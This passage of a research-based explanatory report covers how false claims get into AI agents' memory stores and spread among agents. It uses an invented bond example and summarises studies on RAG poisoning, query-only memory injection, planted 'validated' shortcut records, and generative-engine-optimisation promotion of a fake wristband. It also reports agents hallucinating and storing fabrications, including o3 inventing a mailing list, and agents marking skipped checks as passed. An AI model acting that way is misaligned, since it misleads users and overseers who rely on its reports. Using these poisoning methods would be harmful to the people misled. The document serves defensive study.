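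The planted texts most relevant to the Corvane bond were false statements presented as ordinary knowledge. Unlike some of the other texts, they contained no instruction to save them or do anything else. OpenClaw saved these statements in 8.33% of cases and Hermes in 64.50%. Once saved, they affected a later answer in 5.93% of cases on OpenClaw and 42.12% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a planted statement was saved and then affected an answer, which is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes.

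Hermes and OpenClaw ran the same model, so the more than fiftyfold difference between them must come from the software around it. Hermes has a more permissive rule about what to save, and it summarises its memory once the text passes 2,200 characters. It also adds its saved memory to the model's input at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw consults memory only when the agent chooses to search it. These features made Hermes easier to mislead, but they also help an agent remember useful things.

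These rates don't apply directly to the investment firm. Dash and colleagues excluded stores with several users, and they labeled the planted text as untrusted external data when the agent received it through email, web browsing or Slack. An agent without that warning might save more.

### Two agents that misled themselves

People running agents have published accounts of at least two cases of self-contamination. A developer, חן (Hen), describes one in *Sonnet hallucinated. My agent stored it as fact*. In April 2026 he asked his agent about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that few people could access. The agent's local model was timing out, so a Claude Sonnet model answered instead, and it replied that Claude Mythos was folklore and not a real model. A summarising step then extracted this denial from the conversation and saved it. The published database rows include three false statements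 on the subject, each with the category "fact" and the source "summary".

Four days later he asked again in a new session. The agent repeated the denial and, when he challenged it, listed the saved rows. In a comment under the article, he adds that he had planned for a second model to check claims, but that model had stopped working. This is one developer's account of his own system, although the rows make it unusually easy to see how a hallucination went through compaction and came back as a stored fact. The subject was also a kind of data void, since the product was recent and the model had no information about it.

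In the other case, a false claim spread through a group of agents. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes how agents running on 2025 models tried to organise a party in San Francisco. OpenAI's o3 invented a budget, a phone and a mailing list of 93 people. It told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, although several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. One of them eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk.

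AI Village's explanation is that o3 hallucinated a lot, while the other agents tended to take claims at face value and write them to memory. But the same agents ignored some real artwork that a Gemini model had made and emailed to them. AI Village says it doesn't yet know why some information enters the agents' collective memory and some does not.

### Retrieved, and then believed

Getting into the store is only the start. Zou and colleagues set out two conditions for a planted text to succeed. The retrieval condition is that the text must be among the $k$ results for the target question. The generation condition is that the model should give the false answer when that text is its only context. If $Q$ is the question, $R$ the false answer, $P$ the planted text and $\mathcal{E}(Q)$ the set of results, then

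$$P \in \mathcal{E}(Q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{LLM}(Q, \{P\}) = R$$

A passage that only repeated the question would match it perfectly but give the model no answer, so it would meet one condition and fail the other. The Corvane note meets both without any effort by an attacker, because a clear statement about a subject tends to resemble questions about that subject and to answer them.

In a 2024 experiment reported in *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question in a database of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The system gave the false answer to 97% of the questions, although the attackers could not see the database and could not query the search software or the model. Five texts are about 0.0002% of the store, but the attack depends on their share of the few results that reach the model. The experiment used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The paper mentions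 false news about a company's bankruptcy as a possible use of the attack, but its tests used general-knowledge questions.

The later paper *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports success with only one planted text per question. *MemIncept*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, plants several records that each look harmless but together lead an agent to the attacker's answer. This shows that the generation condition is too strict if it applies to each text separately. For example, one note could say that Corvane is a state agency and another that state agencies guarantee their bonds. Together they imply that Corvane's bonds are guaranteed, though neither note mentions those bonds.

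For agents that write their own memories, *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) adds an earlier condition: the claim must survive the process of writing. The three stages are then writing, retrieval and use. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured all three. They put a malicious instruction into one tool result, let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack, and compared five memory systems. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the model and no special tuning of the planted text, the results were:

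| Memory system | Runs in which the text was stored, at least in part | Later tasks in which it was retrieved | Share of those in which the agent followed it | Share of all later tasks in which the agent followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
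| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, and most of the difference between their results came from retrieval. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned short facts about relationships that left the instruction out. Mem0, which extracts facts from each session instead of keeping the whole record, lost more when storing the text. When the researchers adapted the planted text to each memory system, the figures in the last column rose to between 9% and 46%.

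The difference between an instruction and a false fact affects how to read the table. An agent may ignore a retrieved command because the command is unrelated to its current task, but a question about the Corvane bond makes the Corvane note relevant. Because Mem0 extracts facts, it might also favor a note that consists only of two supposed facts.

### Planting a record by asking questions

Some attacks target an agent's memory and don't need a document. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, assumes that the attacker can write directly to that memory. The attacker plants records containing a trigger, and the agent produces the attacker's output when a later request includes it. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, object that an outsider seldom has such access. Their attack, MINJA, uses only the ordinary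 user interface of an agent whose users share one memory.

The attacker's requests lead the agent to record false reasoning that links one thing to another, for example that patient A's data is now stored under patient B. When someone later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these records as examples of how to answer and looks up patient B. In a simulated web shop, the same method made the agent pursue a different product than the customer wanted. The agent wrote all the false records itself, so a log would list the agent as their author.

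Across the tests, 98.2% of the attack requests produced a false record, and 76.8% of later requests about the target went wrong. The second figure was 57.0% on one set of hospital records, 90.0% on another, and 98.9% in the web shop with GPT-4o. Performance on other requests fell by less than 2 percentage points on average in the hospital and shopping tests, so routine checks of the agent's work would probably not have shown a problem.

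The set-up favoured the attacker. The memories began with four records or none, and in the hospital and shopping tests the researchers mixed 15 attack requests for each target with only 50 ordinary ones. TechRadar cites a January 2026 paper on health-record agents that calls the conditions idealized. The models tested, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are also old.

### Does a fuller store help?

If the Corvane note succeeds because nothing competes with it, adding accurate text to the store should reduce the danger. Some evidence supports this. In a further test, MemoryDojo filled each memory with about 50 harmless past conversations before planting the instruction. With Letta, retrieval fell from 55.66% of later tasks to 7.94%, and the agent no longer followed the instruction in any of them. With A-MEM and Memora, retrieval fell by more than 30 percentage points, to 38% and 44%. But once either of these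 two systems had retrieved the instruction, the agent followed it about as often as before, in about 12% of cases.

When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, MINJA's success rate dropped from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records. On the other set it was still 88.9% with 100 ordinary requests, and in the web shop it hardly changed. They suggest that the planted records were harder to pick out in the first set because its requests were short and had the same structure for every patient.

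This complicates the Corvane example. The ordinary requests in those tests did not concern the targeted patients, so the store held no competing records about the same person, but similar-looking records about other people seem to have kept the planted ones out of the results. The invented scores above assume that the encoder gives real weight to the name "Corvane". In a store with hundreds of notes in the form "The X bond pays Y%", a vector search might return notes about other bonds, although a keyword search would still find the right name. Filling a store with related material can therefore hide a false note from some searches, but it doesn't add the fact that the bond does not exist.

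### What agents do with false search results

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, 2026) tests what happens after retrieval. The researchers' test software, POTEMKIN, sits between an agent and its search tool and can replace results before the agent reads them. They used it in more than 11,000 runs with five agents. They call these frontier agents, though all five ran on models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3.

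About half of the runs concerned false content. The agents judged claims from a fact-checking collection after reading ten retrieved passages, of which none, one, three or five were false. The error rate leaves out cases in which the agent declined to give a verdict:

| False passages out of ten | Verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 40.2% |
| 3 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 57.9% |

The first false passage caused most of the harm, even though nine other passages were available. This suggests that competing text does not protect an agent much once a false passage has reached it. False passages in a neutral, news-agency style misled the agents most often, in 54.8% of cases, compared with 42.4% for a formal style full of citations and 36.9% for a hedged rumour. The research agent's short, flat note about the Corvane bond is closer to the news style than to the other two.

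Zhan and colleagues also compared hedged and confident wordings of the same claims. The agents wrongly rejected true claims 14.5% of the time when the wording was hedged and 6.8% when it was confident. The wording made little difference for false claims. The results for individual models differ in steps of about seven percentage points, which implies only around fifteen claims per condition, so the exact ratio between the two rates is uncertain. If the pattern holds, a careful colleague who writes "no issuer appears to be registered" may have less influence on the adviser agent than one who writes "no issuer is registered".

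Newer models did better but were still often wrong. With five of the ten passages false, five newer models gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time on average, compared with about 58% for the 2024 models. GPT-5.2 was wrong 39.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 26.3%. Labs have since released stronger models, which may be harder to mislead than these figures suggest.

The remaining runs tested whether agents would follow circular references among fake academic papers. The newer models entered these loops in 72.7% of runs on average. Some of the agents that best resisted false content still followed the fake references, so an adviser agent that tried to check a fraudulent prospectus by following its citations could end up reading more of the fraudster's pages.

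### The wristband that did not exist

*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026), a China Daily report, describes a public demonstration of planted web pages in China in March 2026. Journalists from China Media Group invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, that supposedly had quantum-entanglement sensors and could measure blood glucose without a needle. They used Liqing, a platform for generative engine optimization (GEO), which means publishing material in ways that make AI systems more likely to find and repeat it. Within hours after more than a dozen promotional articles appeared, two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband to people who asked about smart wearable devices.

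TechRepublic's *China Probe*, which relies on a South China Morning Post report, adds that the material took the form of expert reviews, industry rankings and user feedback. Accounts differ on who did the work. China Media Project (2026) says an industry insider made up the product in one afternoon as a demonstration for reporters from the state broadcaster CCTV. Either way, it was a test, not a real fraud, but The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that a chatbot also recommended the wristband to users during the week around the broadcast.

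The case goes further than the worked example because the questions in the test were about wearable devices in general, a subject with plenty of genuine products and reviews, and the invented Apollo-9 still got through. A client of the investment firm might likewise ask only for a safe source of income, without ever having heard of the Corvane bond. A question that names the Apollo-9, by contrast, falls into a data void, because all the text about it is false.

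The news reports show that the method can work but not how often, because they don't give the number of questions asked or the share of answers that mentioned the wristband. According to Cheng, two Chinese developers responded cautiously. ByteDance said that such systems did not affect its chatbot Doubao, and Alibaba said that they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement could be true even if Qwen recommended the wristband, since a model can reason soundly from false reviews and still recommend a product that doesn't exist.

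## How does repetition make an unsupported claim look like evidence?

Making the Apollo-9 wristband look popular took more than a dozen promotional articles. Agents that share a store can produce a similar effect from a single note, because they save their work as they go.

Suppose that on Monday a research agent writes that the Corvane bond "appears to pay 9% and may have a state guarantee". On Tuesday an adviser agent finds the note, tells a client that the bond pays 9% and has a state guarantee, and saves the letter in the retrieval store. On Wednesday a risk-checking agent finds both texts, approves the recommendation and logs "state guarantee confirmed in firm records". When a trading agent searches the store on Thursday, it gets a research note, a client letter and a risk approval. These look like three separate sources, but no agent has looked outside the store since Monday.

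Write-back has removed the hedges and turned one document into three. A false claim can also spread without write-back. In an experiment with 540 fabricated claims, acceptance stayed high when agents wrote nothing back. But write-back, unlike messages alone, keeps adding documents that appear to confirm the claim.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a rule for counting the real sources in such a file. Each record $r$ lists its parents, the records it came from, and its roots are

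$$\operatorname{Roots}(r) = \begin{cases} \{r\} & \text{if } r \text{ has no parents} \\ \text{the roots of all its parents} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The letter's parent is the note, and the approval's parents are the note and the letter, so all three records share one root. The rule works only if agents save these links. Without them, each text looks like a separate root, and the error is harder to trace later. Even separate roots can share a mistake, for example if two analysts read the same false press release.

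### How the hedges disappear

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models change the certainty of a text when asked to restate it faithfully. They asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, rewrite them as news or simplify them for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. In one example, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

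Certainty changed in 12.5% to 75.3% of the rewrites, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One exception was Llama 3.3, which lowered certainty more often than it raised it in the medical texts. With whole academic abstracts, all five models raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it.

Write-back is a chain of rewrites, so the most relevant test had each model paraphrase its own output five times. With scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first rewrite. With radiology reports, the change accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Telling the models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but roughly 40% of the rewrites of scientific findings still changed it.

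Belem and colleagues did not test financial text. Their human judges often disagreed about which of two sentences was more certain, so the individual percentages are less reliable than the general direction of the results. A client letter is probably closer to the news task, where changes were most common, than to a plain paraphrase, because the adviser agent writes for a reader who wants a clear answer.

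Short handovers can also strip the caveats from a claim. In *Facts Without Rules* (2026), agents passed on their work in notes of 25 words. The notes often left out limits and conditions but mostly kept the facts needed for the task, in different wording. Such a note would probably keep "pays 9%" but might drop "do not recommend until someone finds the issuer". Forms can have the same effect. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a structured field can hide doubt about whether the value in it is correct. If a trading agent enters "state" in an order form's guarantor box, it has no place to record that the guarantee is uncertain.

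*LProp* (2026) argues that even if the note records the model's confidence, a score alone leaves out the alternatives a later agent would need to revise the judgment. The adviser agent cannot tell from "30% confident" that the 9% may belong to a different bond.

### What three copies are worth

Probability theory determines exactly how much the trading agent should learn from its three documents. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each independent report multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

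Let the chance that the Corvane claim is true start at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and let one genuine report have a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds become 5 to 99, and the probability is 5/104, or about 4.8%. An agent that treats $n$ copies of the report as independent multiplies by 5 each time:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{99}\times 5^n$$

| Copies treated as independent reports | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
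|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 5 to 99 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20.2% |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 55.8% |
| 4 | 625 to 99 | 86.3% |

With three copies, the agent concludes that the claim is more likely true than not. The arithmetic would be right if the reports were independent, such as an entry in a regulator's register, an exchange listing and an audited account. But given the research note, the adviser agent would write much the same letter whether or not the bond exists. The letter's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the probability should stay at 4.8%. If the research agent hallucinated the note, even 4.8% is too high, because the note's likelihood ratio is also close to 1.

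Real reports often fall between exact copies and independent evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source should count as when each is right 65% of the time. They count as three if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are exact copies.

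### Do models make this mistake?

Some current models do the calculation almost perfectly when they have the information. Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models 2,976 small puzzles, each with six reports from two sources, and compared the models' probabilities with the exact answers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave three agreeing reports nearly the correct weight at both intermediate levels of correlation. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three exact copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports, which would raise the probability in the Corvane calculation from 4.8% to about 52%. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability.

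One remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. This made Haiku's answers more accurate when the reports were copies. But it made Opus and Sol less accurate when a source's reports had independent errors, because they followed the instruction and discarded reports that added evidence.

The puzzles stated how reliable each report was, how strongly the reports depended on each other and which source each came from, but the trading agent has none of this information. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models in a situation closer to the agent's. The models judged false claims about invented people, reported by invented news outlets, and could answer "true", "unsure" or "false". The small model phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three identical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 11% to 59%, and accepted all of the claims when the three reports were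 worded differently.

That last result matters most for write-back, because agents that restate a claim produce differently worded copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro took account of a note about where the reports came from, but the two locally run models ignored a note that all the copies were reprints of one wire story. Repetition was less necessary with Gemini Flash, which accepted a single report 93% of the time.

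Other experiments found weaker effects. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models heavily discount exact repetitions. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), repeating a statement raised Qwen2.5-7B's truth rating for it by about a point but had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) gave models up to five copies of the same document, and the share of correct answers hardly changed. However, that test measured whether repetition helps a model answer correctly, not whether it makes a false claim more believable.

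These results are compatible if repetition matters most when a model has no other way to judge a claim, as with invented people or an invented bond. Repetition can also outweigh better evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models generally prefer the more credible of two conflicting sources, but that repeating the less credible source's claim can reverse this preference, and that prompt instructions do not fix the problem well enough. A model could therefore accept a claim repeated in three internal notes over a regulator's page that contradicts it.

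*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether models could tell apart a repeated report, a second publication from the same medical trial and a new trial. As the title suggests, models can recognize that evidence comes from the same trial and still give it too much credit.

### Records of supposed success

If the adviser agent saves its letter as a template, the letter becomes a second statement about the Corvane bond and also an example of how to answer the next client who wants safe income.

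*MemoryGraft* attacks this habit. Its target, the DataInterpreter agent in the MetaGPT software, analyses data and keeps a memory of past tasks. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the memory, $q$ a new request and $R_q$ the way the agent handled it, then after each task judged successful

$$\mathcal{M} \leftarrow \mathcal{M} \cup \{(q, R_q)\}$$

When the next request arrives, the agent retrieves similar records and imitates them. In the attack, a harmless-looking documentation file contains code that, when the agent runs it, adds 100 sound records and 10 bad ones to the memory. Each bad record describes a dangerous shortcut as a past success and is labeled "validated" and "safe". In one, the shortcut is to skip the checks on a data file and mark them as passed.

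The researchers then gave the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, 12 ordinary requests. Bad records made up only 9% of its memory but 23 of the 48 records it retrieved (47.9%). The attackers had worded the bad records to resemble common requests, and a record needed to rank high in only one of the agent's two searches, keyword or vector, to be retrieved.

The 47.9% measures retrieval. The paper reports that the agent then adopted the shortcuts but doesn't give a rate, and 12 handwritten requests are a small sample. Still, the problem could grow through the update rule. If the agent imitates a bad record and someone judges the result successful, the memory gains another bad record, this one made by the agent itself.

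*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose memories mixed sound and misleading entries. It used 108 questions in seven fields, including finance, and 83 workflow tasks in which an agent uses tools. Some of the misleading entries endorsed the same bad advice and appeared to come from several sources. In a finance example, a user who has sat through market falls without selling asks about a fund that triples the movements of the S&P 500, and the assistant treats the user's record of not selling as a reason to buy.

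Nine models answered three related requests in a row, and the software added each answer to the memory. In half of the runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer was misled, a category that included failing to warn about the risk. These are the averages across the nine models:

| Task | Added to memory after each round | Misled in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
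|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Answer only | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Questions | Answer and biased feedback | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Workflows | Answer only | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Workflows | Answer and biased feedback | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

(The paper's text gives combined averages of 71.6%, 84.9% and 87.8% for the runs with feedback. Its detailed results, used here, put the first of these at about 75.4%.)

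For questions, write-back alone made no difference by the third round, but write-back with approval added about ten percentage points. The workflow figures rose even without feedback, though memory may not be the main reason. When Xie and colleagues gave two of the models the same workflows with no memory, their rates rose just as much, from about 78% to 89%, so the later tasks were probably harder.

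In the question tests, three models were misled in 40% of first-round answers without a memory and 79% with a misleading one. A tool for correcting memory entries, together with web search, reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round rate from 67% to 19%, but with biased feedback the rate rose to 30% by the third round.

At the investment firm, the biased feedback could come from clients. A client is likely to thank the adviser agent for finding a bond that guarantees 9% and may complain if told that no such bond can be found, but neither reaction is evidence about the bond.

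### Why agents adopt each other's claims

Confident wording did little to make agents accept false claims in the POTEMKIN experiments. Apparent support has a clearer effect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) kept a false claim the same but varied its stated source. Models followed the claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert, a reference work or several independent sources than when the prompt presented it only as the user's belief. For most models, a user's remark that a tool had returned the same answer was nearly as persuasive as an actual tool result.

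The risk-checking agent's log entry, "state guarantee confirmed in firm records", is one such remark. It records a successful lookup, but nothing shows the trading agent that the lookup found only the research note and a letter based on it.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tests whether agreement among peers changes a model's answers. It adapts Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers after hearing others give them. Its benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model first answers alone, then answers again after seeing the replies of six peers. The conformity rate is the share of questions it got right alone but wrong in the group.

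Weng and colleagues tested 11 models in several situations. In one, all six peers simply gave the same wrong answer. In another, the peers were right in earlier rounds and wrong in the last, which tests misplaced trust. They also reversed this, with peers who had been wrong before and were now right, to see whether the model would reject a good answer because of its source. The results for the largest model in each family were:

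| Model | Peers wrong | Peers right before, wrong now | Peers wrong before, right now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

Four of the five models were more easily persuaded by a wrong peer when that peer had a good record. At the investment firm, the research agent may have been right about a hundred real bonds before it wrote about Corvane, which could make the other agents more likely to believe its false claim. The last column suggests that they may also ignore a correct report that the bond does not exist if it comes from an agent that has made mistakes before.

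The conformity rate includes some answer changes that would have happened anyway, since models do not always give the same answer twice. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Size also made a large difference within a family. Qwen2-7B, a smaller version of Qwen2-72B, changed 95.3% of its correct answers when six peers gave wrong ones.

Dissent usually reduced conformity, but not always. For Qwen2-72B, having one peer disagree with the other five raised the conformity rate in the trust test from about 30% to 39.9%. Asking a model for its reasons is also an unreliable check. When Weng and colleagues questioned two models about cases in which the models had conformed, Llama3-70B cited the group's influence in its answers in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260.

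### A reproduction number for false claims

In an epidemic, the reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, applies the idea to agents that read each other's answers over several rounds. The starting point is the probability $P$ that a receiving agent adopts a claim from a sending agent in a given round:

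$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = \beta_1 c - \beta_2 D + \beta_3 S$$

Here $c$ is the sender's confidence in the claim, from 0 to 1, $D$ is the difference in meaning between the two agents' answers, and $S$ is the sender's influence due to its place in the network. The weights $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ set how much each matters. The fraction turns the sum $x$, which can be any number, into a probability.

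This example uses invented weights of 2, 3 and 1, a disagreement of 0.8 and an influence of 0.2. If the research agent's confidence in the Corvane claim is 0.3, the sum is −1.6 and the adviser agent has a 17% probability of adopting the claim. If the confidence is 0.9, the sum is −0.4 and the probability is 40%. The formula has no term for whether the claim is true. It also assumes that confidence persuades, so its results are not separate evidence for that assumption.

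The reproduction number adds up these probabilities for every link from a sender to a receiver and divides by the number of agents, $N$:

$$\mathcal{R}_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{links}} P$$

If six agents all read one another, each can pass a claim to five others. An agent that holds the claim will pass it to more than one other agent, on average, when the average probability of transmission per link is above 20%.

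Jamshidi tested six agents, two each running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, on 1,317 general-knowledge questions. The agents answered in five rounds and saw their neighbours' previous answers each time. In the tests of network shape, which included deliberate attacks, the agents formed a ring, a fully connected group or a "scale-free" network, where a few hubs have most of the links (a loose description when there are only six members):

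| Network | Reproduction number, no defence | With defence | False share of claims, no defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 0.61 | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| Fully connected | 1.13 | 0.81 | 12.6% | 7.3% |
| Scale-free | 1.21 | 0.92 | 13.9% | 8.6% |

In Jamshidi's study, more links between agents gave false claims more routes to spread, and hubs spread them most widely. A shared store resembles a hub because every agent reads it, but the agents in the study exchanged answers directly and had no long-term memory.

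The defence gives less weight to agents that have recently made false claims, checks claims against outside evidence, and shuts out any agent whose share of false claims exceeds 20%. In the main comparison, it cut the reproduction number from 1.08 to 0.81 and the false share of claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. Of the three measures, outside checking was the most effective on its own, reducing the false share to 8.9%. But the checker has to be fairly reliable. When the researcher made 30% of its verdicts wrong, the defended group's reproduction number rose to 1.07.

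Small differences in such a number compound. Starting from ten adoptions, the number of new adoptions after five rounds would be

$$10\times 1.08^5 \approx 14.7 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 10\times 0.81^5 \approx 3.5$$

So ten adoptions become about 15 without the defence, and 3 or 4 with it. A claim can still do harm before it dies out, even when the number is below 1. Including the first ten, there would be about 38 adoptions in total at 0.81 and about 73 at 1.08.

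A group of six agents cannot include the projected 15 believers in the Corvane bond claim. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number for large populations, where an infected person keeps meeting people who have not had the disease. In a group of six, only five other agents can adopt a claim after the first one holds it. The projection makes sense only as an average over many claims and questions, with a few adoptions of each.

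Jamshidi's figure is calculated from modelled probabilities rather than by counting adoptions. In the published algorithm, a successful draw adds the neighbour's answer to the agent's input, which is closer to being shown a claim than to believing it. The figure also depends on the number of rounds and agents. Without the defence it was 0.78 after one round and 1.32 after ten, and it rose from 0.89 with three agents to 1.31 with twelve.

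Some of the results do not fit the usual reading of the reproduction number, in which spread dies out below 1. With the defence, the number was 0.81, yet the share of claims that were false was 8% higher in the last round than in the first. New hallucinations could explain this, since they add false claims that no agent passed on. It is harder to explain why a single agent, with no others to infect, has a reproduction number of 0.34, or why the average cascade reached 7.6 under the heaviest attack on a system of six agents.

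The comparisons between designs are more useful than the threshold because they hold most of the set-up constant. In one comparison, the undefended group made false claims slightly less often than a single agent did (11.8% against 13.1%), which goes against the idea that conversation between agents mainly spreads errors. Agents can correct one another when at least one of them has the answer, and on general-knowledge questions one of the six often does. The four agents at the investment firm, however, have no information about the Corvane bond beyond what is in the store.

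## How far does a planted falsehood spread among agents, and does it last?

Researchers have measured how far a false claim spreads through a group by giving it to one agent and counting how many of the others repeat it.

In an early test, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, tampered with one agent and then put it in a group chat with others. They trained its model to support its answers with persuasive evidence, then edited in one false fact, for example that the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football. After the chat, the other agents gave the false answer to between 22% and 51% of the questions, depending on the model and the dataset. The same models had given it at most about 5% of the time when asked alone. False claims designed to provoke conflict spread less, to between 10% and 18%.

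The falsehoods also persisted after the chat ended. Ju and colleagues put 1,000 conversations in a retrieval store, only one of them about the false fact, and agents that later searched the store gave the false answer in 18.5% to 50.7% of cases. The three models (Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B) were small and are now obsolete. The attacker also needed full control of one agent's model, whereas later experiments needed only an instruction.

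### One promoter and five honest agents

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* describes the most detailed of these experiments. The researchers invented 540 claims that a made-up thing belongs to a larger group, such as the claim that OpenAI released a small model called Nano Guava. They checked that none of these things existed, then built a simulated web from 1,618 real pages that covered related subjects but didn't mention the invented names.

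Six agents discussed each claim, all running the same model in the main tests. One, the promoter, was instructed to argue for the claim and never change its position. The other five were "honest", meaning only that nobody had told them what to conclude.

Only the promoter acted at first, sending a message and publishing an article on the simulated web. In each of the ten rounds that followed, every agent searched the web with the claim as its query and read the top three pages, along with its neighbours' latest messages and its own private notes. It then answered "accept", "reject" or "uncertain", sent a short message and rewrote its notes. An honest agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find in the next round, so the simulated web was the shared store for write-back.

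Let $q$ be the claim, $V_i$ the messages that agent $i$ receives, $W_i$ its search results and $M_i$ its notes. Its model $\pi_{\theta_i}$ turns these into a stance $s_i$ and a message $m_i$ in round $t$:

$$(s_i(t),\, m_i(t)) = \pi_{\theta_i}\big(q,\; V_i(t-1),\; W_i(t),\; M_i(t-1)\big)$$

The acceptance rate is the share of the honest agents, $\mathcal{H}$, that accept the claim:

$$R(t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} \mathbb{1}\,[\,s_i(t)=\text{accept}\,]$$

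If four of the five honest agents accept, $R$ is 80%. The promoter does not count, since it accepts by instruction.

### How many agents accepted the claims

The researchers tested ten models in three network shapes. These are the averages across the three shapes:

| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Acceptance rate after ten rounds | Claims that all five honest agents accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
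| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2% | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 91.2% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% | 31.8% |

In individual networks, the rate after ten rounds ranged from 33.7% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.0% for Qwen3-32B. The starting figures were low partly because the researchers had dropped every candidate claim that Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of four of the tested models, accepted without evidence.

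Larger models were not reliably safer; the smallest of the four had the lowest acceptance rate. The number in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

The last two columns have similar values, so most claims were accepted by either all the honest agents or almost none. With Claude Sonnet 5, all five honest agents accepted 31.8% of the claims, and the average acceptance rate for the remaining claims was only about 5%. This pattern could come from persuasion among the agents or from their similarity, since five copies of one model that read much the same pages will often reach the same answer independently.

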